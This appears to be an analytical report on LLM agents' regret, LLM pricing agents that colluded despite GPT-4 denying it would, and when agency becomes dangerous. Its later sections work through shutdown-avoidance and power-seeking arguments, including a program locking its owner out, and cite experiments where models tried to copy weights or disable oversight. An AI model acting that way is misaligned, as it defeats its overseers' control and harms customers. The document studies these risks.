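The games included six standard two-player games and 100 randomly generated ones with three or four players. Each model saw what its own actions would have earned against the other players' strategies, but not the full payoff table. The models' regret was again low, and in most games it was lower than that of the standard algorithms. Low regret in the prisoner's dilemma means that the models mostly defected, since every round of cooperation adds to external regret.

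### Patterns that GPT-4 could and could not handle

Follow the leader does very badly when the losses of two actions alternate, but GPT-4 used the alternation to predict the next loss. In another sequence, the losses alternated for a while and then one action became permanently worse. With the full history, GPT-4 had negative regret, so it did better than every fixed action. With only the totals, its regret was much higher. A summary had helped GPT-4 in the bandit test, but here it left out the order of the losses, which GPT-4 needed to detect the pattern.

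Park and colleagues then made the pattern harder to predict. One action had a loss of between 9 and 10 points and the other had a loss of 25/t points in round t, up to a maximum of 10, and the two losses switched actions every round. Over 20 runs, neither test ruled out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo was growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

The models also failed against an opponent who saw the model's probabilities each round, then assigned a loss of 10 points to the likelier action and none to the other. A player who always puts 70% on one action loses 7 points a round on average. The two actions' losses add up to 10 points a round, so the better action over the whole game loses at most 5 a round on average, and the player's regret grows by at least 2 points a round. Hedge avoids this because each loss pushes its probabilities back towards an even split.

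A failure like this is more informative than many successes, because a no-regret learner has to do well against every opponent. But Park and colleagues say they are not taking a position on whether language models are no-regret learners. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so current models may not fail in the same way.

### How ordinary training might produce a no-regret rule

The models' explanations of their choices tended to describe adding up or averaging past results and then randomizing. The follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm does the same thing, and Park and colleagues suggest how a model could learn it from text.

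Suppose a training text says that someone clicked on film A three times, film B eight times and film C five times, and later named B as their favourite. The clicks are noisy evidence of an underlying preference that the text never states. A model that learns to predict the favourite has to learn how likely each film is, given the clicks. If the preferences and the noise are both normally distributed, the preference given the clicks is also normally distributed, with its centre near the average of the evidence. Giving each film the correct probability then has the same effect as adding normal noise to each film's total and picking the highest.

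The noise in this rule grows roughly as √t, while a real difference between the totals grows as t, so early choices are quite random and later ones mostly follow the evidence. Park and colleagues prove that such a model has low regret even against an opponent who changes at will, although every preference in the model's training data stayed fixed.

They call this account hypothetical, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what data GPT-4 was trained on. They also fitted the noise level to GPT-4's play. The fitted rule predicted GPT-4's regret well on the sequences where GPT-4 succeeded, but not on those where it failed. The rule also cannot explain GPT-4's success with alternating losses, because it uses only total losses, which contain no information about order.

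### Training a network on regret itself

Developers could also train for low regret directly. Park and colleagues propose a training objective called the regret loss, which is the model's regret on the worst possible sequence:

Regret loss = max over all sequences of losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_T of the model's regret

Finding the worst sequence is usually too hard, so the trainer samples many sequences and gives the most weight to those with the highest regret. Nobody has to label the correct action in each round.

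For a very simple network, they worked out what this training produces. Language models use an operation called attention to decide how much weight each earlier part of the input gets. In a network with one layer of the simplest kind of attention, each past round contributes a transformed copy of its losses, multiplied by a score for how much that round matters. Park and colleagues prove that if the network minimizes the average squared regret on random sequences, every round gets the same score. When the losses of different actions are uncorrelated, the output is:

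−c × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_t)

Here c is a positive number, so the network adds up the losses and moves in the opposite direction. With the output adjusted to stay within the allowed range, this is a version of follow the regularized leader. Small networks trained on the regret loss also did well on both of the sequences that GPT-4 had failed on, although GPT-4 had lower regret in the random games.

That proof covered learners that choose a point in a ball rather than an action from a list. In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) extended the analysis to lists of actions. They found settings at which the network gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−k × that action's total loss), which is Hedge with learning rate k. This rate shrinks roughly as 1/√T, as does the learning rate that minimizes Hedge's regret bound.

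The proof shows only that these settings are a stationary point, where the slope of the training objective is zero, so training could end up somewhere else. In three training runs from random starting points, with three actions and 20 rounds, it ended up close. On average, moving 2.7% of the network's probability to different actions was enough to match Hedge. A network with exactly these settings would have Hedge's guarantee, because it would perform the same calculation.

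The same paper introduces a loss for swap regret. Its network has one attention unit, or head, for each action, and at the stationary point each head acts as a separate copy of Hedge. The network combines their recommendations by choosing odds that stay the same if it draws an action and then follows the recommendation of that action's head. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The head for A recommends A with probability 80%, and the head for B recommends A with probability 40%. The network then plays A two-thirds of the time, because 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 40% = 2/3. Since the odds are the same either way, the network's swap regret is at most the sum of the heads' regrets.

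Two such networks played each other in a 20-round variant of rock-paper-scissors. Either could have gained at most 0.063 points a round by replacing one action with another, compared with 0.111 for players who chose at random and 0.062 for the classical algorithm. Park and Ozdaglar had to multiply the learned rate by the number of actions to get this result. Without that step, the figure was 0.097.

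Low swap regret would be useful in a pricing program, because Nisan and Zerah proved that two sellers with low swap regret end up near the competitive price. But the July 2026 results are about tiny networks with full information, and Park and Ozdaglar leave language models for later work.

### Retraining a model on its best runs

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, developed a method that does work with language models, called Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning:

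1. Describe a decision in ordinary language, such as choosing among three kinds of advertising, and generate rewards for it at random.
2. Let the model play the scenario several times, writing out its reasoning.
3. Calculate the regret of each run and keep the runs with the lowest regret. The trainer can do this because the trainer generated the rewards.
4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce those runs, including the reasoning, and repeat.

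The method does not require an algorithm for the model to imitate. It also works on models whose weights are secret, as long as the owner offers fine-tuning. The table shows regret with full information for Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) over 50 rounds and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini over 25 rounds. Both games were longer than the ones used in training.

| Model and rewards | Average regret before and after | Worst run before and after |
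|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, uniform | 28.5 → 12.1 | 227 → 122 |
| Gemma 2, normal | 20.6 → 20.5 | 137 → 93 |
| Gemma 2, waves | 18.0 → 13.3 | 187 → 140 |
| GPT-4o mini, uniform | 22.3 → 17.1 | 71 → 40 |
| GPT-4o mini, normal | 27.4 → 25.6 | 57 → 53 |
| GPT-4o mini, waves | 11.2 → 9.8 | 41 → 40 |

The improvement also carried over to new types of reward, to four or five actions, and to scenarios written by a different language model. It was less certain with bandit feedback, where final regret before and after training did not differ significantly for Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B on a type of reward they had not seen in training. When rewards drifted over 100 rounds, the share of GPT-4o mini's runs that missed the best action at the end fell from 32% to 18% with five actions, but rose from 18% to 22% with three. A bandit run can also have low regret because the model settled on the right option early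 by luck, and training on that run would reinforce a bad habit.

This training is an outer loop that scores runs of up to 25 rounds. But the rewards do not depend on the model's earlier moves, so the model gains nothing by trying to influence later rounds. Park and colleagues did not train on games against opponents who react. Training against tit-for-tat, for example, would favour cooperation if it kept the runs with the highest total reward, but defection if it kept those with the lowest external regret.

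### Players that look past the next move

External regret also underrates a player who thinks ahead. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had two copies of the open model Qwen 3.5-27B play five repeated games against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other lost 5.

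Kang compared three ways of choosing a move:

- The model picks a move directly, with its extended reasoning switched off.
- The model predicts the opponent's next move and then picks the best reply.
- The model picks the opponent's likely strategy from a short list. Software then simulates several of the player's own strategies against it and chooses the one that earns the most.

Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang described a cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the players to expect it from their opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, that strategy is to cooperate, but defect for three rounds after being exploited.

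Predicting the opponent's next move does not help a player cooperate in this game. If the opponent is about to cooperate, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. But the opponent then defects for three rounds, and the player can earn at most 0 points in each instead of 3. Defecting therefore gains 2 points but later loses at least 9, and a player can see that loss only by looking beyond the next round.

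The results fit this arithmetic. In all five games, the players that simulated strategies followed the cooperative path in at least 99.5% of the late rounds that Kang scored, while the other two kinds of player never did. When the players had to learn their payoffs from noisy results, those that simulated strategies followed the path in 73% to 79% of these rounds, and the others in at most 15%.

Ranking these players by external regret would put them in the wrong order, as it did against tit-for-tat. Over 200 rounds, two cooperators each earn 600 points and have a regret of 400, while two constant defectors each earn nothing and have a regret of zero.

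Kang also proves that players of this type eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The proof excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, and it assumes that the opponent's true strategy is on the list and that play eventually reveals that strategy or one equivalent for planning. These are strong assumptions for a market where the other seller may be using unknown software. The experiment is good evidence about the combined system but much weaker evidence about the model alone, because Kang wrote the list of strategies and ordinary software compared their long-run results.

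### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave language models much less help. They put two GPT-4 pricing agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. It also wrote down plans and insights, which the script added to its next prompt. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through prices.

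Prices ended up above the competitive level within 300 rounds. The Q-learning programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, so the objection that learning is too slow to matter in practice does not apply to these agents. Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2 and note that several airlines have begun using generative AI tools for pricing.

They also compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was important and warned against anything that would undermine it. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to considerably higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. Agents with the first version also said, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so the difference was not due to a lack of that knowledge.

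The agents' notes suggested a reason, since some warned against starting a price war, especially under the instructions that led to higher prices. To check whether such notes affected the price, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its insights. The next price rose by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and the unit cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Deleting the insights may also have affected the price, but it cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

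It is less clear that the agents punished price cuts. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, an agent lowered its price by about one cent after its competitor cut by ten cents, and the effect then faded. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But if both sellers charged 1.78 and one dropped to 1.58 for a single round, as in the Q-learning example, it would gain about 0.032 immediately and lose only about 0.021 from a response of this size. The estimate is imprecise, so the true response might be large enough to deter the cut. Alternatively, the agents may have kept prices high because they wrongly expected their competitor to respond to a cut with a price war.

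Fish and colleagues did not report the agents' regret, but two sellers who both keep prices near the monopoly level build up external regret, as the Q-learning programs did. Yet GPT-4 had low external regret in most of the games in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*. The prompts probably explain part of the difference. In those games, the model saw what each action would have earned with the opponents' strategies held fixed, which makes defection and undercutting look good. The pricing agents saw only what had happened, and their instructions were about the long run.

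### Equal regret, different players

Two players can have the same regret for different reasons. Suppose Hedge and a language model each play 100 rounds of the report's original prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who always defects. With η = 0.1, Hedge cooperates about seven times on average, mostly near the start, before defection's growing lead in total payoff makes cooperation unlikely. The model also cooperates seven times, but it spreads these rounds out to see whether the opponent will respond. Cooperating earns one point less per round than defecting, so both players have a regret of about 7.

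Now tit-for-tat replaces the opponent. Hedge has about a one in 22,000 chance of cooperating in the next round, and any cooperation it gets in return would add more to its total for defection than to its total for cooperation. When the model next tests the opponent by cooperating, tit-for-tat cooperates in reply, and the model may keep cooperating. Regret over the first 100 rounds would not have revealed this difference, but changing the opponent does, as it did for the block learner.

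The earlier checks show where to look for such differences:

| Check | Hedge | A language model that sets prices |
|---|---|---|
| State | One total for each action | Up to 100 rounds of history, and plans in its own words |
| Horizon | One round, fixed by the update rule | Depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training |
| Action scope | The listed actions | The same, if the script accepts nothing but a price |
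| Proof | Low regret against every opponent | None; tests cover only the opponents and prompts tried |

Hedge and the pricing agents differ most clearly on the state check. The pricing agents' notes can express the idea that a price cut might start a price war, and editing those notes changed the price. Someone could also edit Hedge's totals to make it favour a high price, but the totals cannot express that idea.

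A language model that can only choose from the same list of prices is as limited in its actions as Hedge, but it can do more if the shop also gives it an email account. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

The owner cannot fill the gap in the last row by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices, the answer was no. Yet the agents that had kept prices high also ran on GPT-4.

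## Which features of agency make a system dangerous

A pricing program can overcharge customers without planning or protecting itself. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a different harm, in which a system gathers resources or stops people from switching it off because this helps with its main task. Hedge is an agent by some tests and not by others, so the word "agent" is a poor guide to which systems will do this, and it is more useful to ask what the behaviour requires.

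### When preventing shutdown pays

Drexler reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental subgoals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. These help with so many long-term goals that we might expect a capable system to pursue them even if we don't know its goal.

Suppose the headphone program earns $20 an hour, and there is a 1% chance that the owner will switch it off for good at the end of this hour. The program could lock the owner out of the controls, but doing so would reduce this hour's profit by $5. If its objective covers only this hour, the lockout loses $5. Each later hour the objective covers adds 20 cents to the expected benefit, so the lockout pays once the objective covers more than 25 later hours. If the objective covers a year, the expected gain is about $1,750.

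This calculation needs an objective that counts later hours and an action that can reach the controls. The program must also find that action. A system with a good model of the world could work out what the controls do and succeed on its first attempt. A learner without a model can find the action by trial and error, as the weekly version of the headphone program did when it learned to favour strategies that kept it running. But such a learner needs many shutdowns to learn from, so it is much less of a threat to an owner who only has to switch it off once.

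Drexler replies that the argument applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. For a bounded task such as translating a sentence, gathering resources for later would be a waste. Developers can also train a system not to spend effort on planning that its task doesn't need. He thinks practically all useful tasks are bounded or can be, including monitoring and upgrading other services.

The headphone program's task has no end date, but the reply still holds for duration, because an hourly learner's objective does not include later hours.

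A system's scope is separate from its time horizon. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible game of chess, could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. An hourly profit objective has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the program could take the rival's website offline at five past two, it would sell more headphones by three o'clock. It cannot do this because it can only choose among twenty prices, not because its horizon is short.

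Drexler also accepts that something like these subgoals appears across a whole economy. For example, software tends to stay in service if it is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation. He calls such tendencies "tropisms", like a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. He is right that no single program need be trying to survive. But if shop owners keep whichever programs earn the most over a year, they may still end up with programs that are hard to remove, so the assessor has to check the outer loop as well.

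### When power-seeking follows

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They measure the power of a situation, or state, by how well an agent could do from there on average, over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V(s) is the highest total reward an agent can get starting from s. The discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count, from not at all (0) to as much as present ones (1). Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward the agent has already secured, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

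"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, a choice that leaves more options open is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any set of rewards, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle them among the states favour the choice as oppose it. Being switched off usually leaves an agent in a single state forever, so it tends to lose this comparison. In Pac-Man, for example, the best long-run policies tend to avoid dying, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

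A small example shows how much the horizon matters. An agent can switch itself off and stay in that one state, or enter a room with nine states. Once inside, it can move to any of the nine and stay there. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

| Discount rate | Chance that switching off is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| Close to 1 | 10% |

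With a discount rate of 0, only the next state counts, and the entrance to the room and the off state are equally likely to have the higher reward. With a rate close to 1, the agent can compare the off state with the best of the nine. The highest of nine rewards averages 0.9 and a single reward averages 0.5, so the chance in the right-hand column is 1 − [0.5(1 − γ) + 0.9γ].

Turner and colleagues make the same point about a discount rate of 0 in their example. Their most general result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

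The classical model of online learning has a single state, but Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so we can represent each of the headphone program's prices as a state. From any price, the program can move to any other or stay where it is. Every price therefore gives it the same power under their definition, at any discount rate, and no choice of price is more power-seeking than another.

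In real markets, a low price may start a price war, and a bad day may lead the owner to switch the program off. Because these effects last, the model needs more than one state, and some prices then keep more options open than others. A one-hour horizon still prevents a general tendency to favour those prices, so the assessor can rely on it even where the single-state assumption fails, but a one-year horizon doesn't give this protection.

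In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a similar conclusion for systems of any intelligence. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and proves that, in a one-off decision, it is as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, even if option A is "survive". With three or more options, and a further assumption about how the desires are distributed, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that this generally favours survival or gathering resources. A series of decisions adds a bias towards keeping choices open. For example, if the agent can take the first of ten prizes today or wait for the others, it will probably wait, because the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best.

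But keeping choices open is different from staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias towards having choices later makes the agent more likely to play. Gallow does find that agents often have reason to preserve their desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require this.

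Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original argument. He defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, and may accept a loss or a risk to reach it. Survival usually meets this condition, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

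Most real choices open some options and close others, and then the agent's goals matter. Here is Tarsney's example with ten possible outcomes:

| What the agent can do | Success if nine outcomes are good | Success if only one is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome | 100% | 11% |
| Raise any one outcome's chance to 25% | 92% | 25% |

An easy-to-please agent prefers the first position, and a hard-to-please agent prefers the second. No ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices. Near-absolute power is an exception because it suits almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be more predictive for a system with a real chance of dominating everyone else than for one with many strong rivals.

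Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usefulness of power to AI systems is not enough to show that they threaten humanity. Money would help most of us with our goals, but few of us would rob a bank for it, because we care about other things too. Someone must also show that the systems would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower people permanently. Thorstad thinks the theorems establish neither.

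In one example, Thorstad challenges the counting itself by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the room, so by the same reasoning most agents should now go there. An intelligent agent would presumably notice that these states are much like being off, but then the number of states was never much evidence of what it would do. This objection also applies to the example with nine states, which assumed that every reward was independent.

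The objection is weaker when we know what the system optimizes. The gain from locking the owner out followed from assuming that the program maximizes profit over many hours, not from assuming a random goal. An assessor who knows a system's objective should do this kind of calculation instead of asking what most possible systems would do.

Thorstad also doubts that modern systems would misunderstand their goals badly enough to cause a catastrophe. To illustrate, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model can produce the right answer, but it is weak evidence of how the model would act. ChatGPT also gave a reassuring answer about collusion, but pricing agents that ran on GPT-4 kept prices high.

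### Lists of risky features

Other researchers have listed the features that make a system more agentic or more risky. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues name four: how much the designer leaves unspecified about how to reach the goal, how much the system affects the world without a person in between, how goal-directed it is, and how far ahead it plans. In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel listed autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because such an agent might behave well only during tests.

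The headphone program scores very differently across these lists. Nobody approves its prices, so it scores high on autonomy and directness, but it scores low on generality and planning and falls outside Cohen and colleagues' category. Adding up the scores would hide how a low score on one feature can make a high score on another harmless. For example, a system that acts without approval is not very worrying if it can only choose among twenty prices.

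*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) grades systems by how they generate actions, model the results and adapt. Its definition builds on the one in *Discovering Agents* but also requires a model of outcomes, which Hedge lacks. The paper grades a language model below a robotic gripper for its outcome model, on the grounds that the gripper models what its movements will do, whereas the language model only associates prompts with responses. Even if that is right, most people would consider it riskier to give a language model their bank password than to let a gripper pick up a box. The grades describe how a system chooses its actions, but the danger also depends on which actions it can take.

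### Pressure to turn tools into agents

An owner may start with a limited tool and remove the limits later. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push owners to do this. As the software gets faster, waiting for a person's approval takes up a larger share of the time needed for each decision. If approval takes half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed.

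The essay's chess example suggests that the person may eventually contribute little besides mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the players handed over more decisions, and by about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Commercial systems have moved the same way. YouTube, for instance, replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning.

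Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. A bandit algorithm that chooses what to try next has much lower regret than one that follows a fixed schedule, and it is better at finding the best option. The headphone shop uses a learner for this reason.

This explains well why owners remove approval steps, but it doesn't show that they will give every system every power. The shop gains from faster pricing and perhaps from letting the program buy advertising, but it has no obvious reason to let the program change its own off switch. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the process down, though he expects the pressure to remain.

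### Harm without agency

Some people think agency is the wrong thing to worry about, because harm comes from how widely people use a system and what they use it for. Gwern's essay argues that agents are important, but it also contains a good example of this kind of harm. A navigation app only gives advice, but it can make traffic worse because so many drivers follow it.

Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between a ring road that always takes 60 minutes and a short road that takes 30 minutes with 500 cars on it and 60 minutes with 1,000. A navigation app sends each driver whichever way is faster at that moment. The short road is faster until everyone is on it, so all the drivers end up there and take 60 minutes. If half of them had taken each road, the average would have been 45 minutes. The app has no long-term goal, and it gives every driver correct advice.

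Miehling and colleagues argue more generally that people underestimate risk when they look at one model at a time, because simple agents can have advanced capabilities when they interact. The pricing experiments support the claim about risk, since a seller that never reacts to its competitor can raise prices just by sharing a market with a no-regret learner. Drexler's list of the risks of AI services includes addictive applications and helping people with bad intentions, and neither requires a service to have goals of its own.

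These harms are probably more common today than harm from power-seeking, but they are usually easier to correct. Once the city notices the traffic jams, it can ask the company to change the app, and the app will do nothing to stop it. People may resist because the old version makes money, and that can be a serious obstacle. A system that also resists correction adds a second obstacle, and it may hide the evidence that anything needs correcting.

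### Three systems compared

The table compares a headphone program that uses Hedge, a video recommender and a language-model assistant. The recommender's owner retrains it regularly and keeps the versions with the highest engagement over a year. The assistant saves notes between conversations and can send email and make payments from its user's accounts.

| Feature | Hedge price-setter | Recommender | Assistant |
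|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Low: each update counts one hour | High: selection favours whatever raises a year's viewing | Varies: a minute for a quick question, months for a standing instruction |
| Model of the world | None: one total per price | Medium: predicts what viewers will watch | High: broad knowledge of people, companies and software |
| Range of actions | Low: twenty prices | Medium: chooses what people see | High: whatever email and money can do |
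| Influence over resources and shutdown | None | Indirect: the owner keeps versions that hold viewers | Direct: it could pay for computing or copy its notes elsewhere |
| Approval before it acts | None | None | Depends on the settings |
| People affected | One shop's customers | Possibly millions | The user and their contacts, for each copy |

Of the three, the recommender is the most likely to do widespread harm without a technical fault. If viewers who watch late into the night add to yearly engagement, selection will favour versions that keep them awake. The recommender meets the conditions for power-seeking less fully because it can only show videos. It might become hard to replace if viewers grow attached to it, but it cannot move money or change its own permissions.

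The assistant comes closest to meeting all of those conditions. Most requests still resemble Drexler's translation task, because they end when the user has an answer. But the assistant can take unexpected steps even within a short task. Miehling and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated workplace that could not find the person it was supposed to contact, so it renamed another user to match. They also cite controlled experiments in which some models tried to copy their own weights or disable oversight that interfered with a goal. These experiments show that models can take such steps, but because the tests were artificial, they do not measure how often an assistant would do so in ordinary use.

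To see which features matter most, we can change the price-setter one feature at a time:

| Change to the price-setter | What it could then do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a model of the market | Find profitable prices sooner | No price above $98 |
| Count a year's profit | Learn to keep the rival's prices high | No price above $98 |
| Accept any command that the shop's accounts allow | Spend money, mislead customers or lock the owner out | Only the permissions on those accounts |

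Of the three changes, widening the range of actions makes the price-setter most like the assistant, and it is dangerous even with a one-hour horizon. For example, if the profit log leaves out advertising costs, the program could spend all the money in the shop's bank account on advertisements to raise this hour's sales. The other two changes leave the price limit in place, so the worst overcharge per pair stays the same.

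Hedge alone could not use this change, because it needs a separate total for every action and there are far too many possible commands. The shop would probably use a language model to write the commands. The model would come with knowledge of the world, so one purchase could change two rows of the table.

Once the program can reach the controls, its horizon matters next, because how far ahead its objective extends determines whether locking the owner out is worth $5. A model of the world comes after that, because it might let the program succeed on its first attempt. Without one, the program would have to try commands more or less at random, and the owner would probably see failed attempts in the log before one succeeded. Memory matters mainly in combination with a long horizon, because it lets a plan continue after a conversation ends.

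This order reflects how bad the worst case could be. If the only question were whether a system would benefit from seeking power, the horizon would come first, since a program whose objective covers only one hour gains nothing from protecting its future. But an owner is often less certain of a system's horizon than of its permissions, especially with a language model, so it is safer to start by restricting its actions. For the assistant, that could mean a spending limit, approval before each payment, and no access to its own settings.

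The assistant's time horizon is harder to control because a user can change it without any engineering. A user who asks for a train ticket gives the assistant a task that ends in a few minutes. If the same user types "keep my business profitable", the assistant has an objective with no end date.
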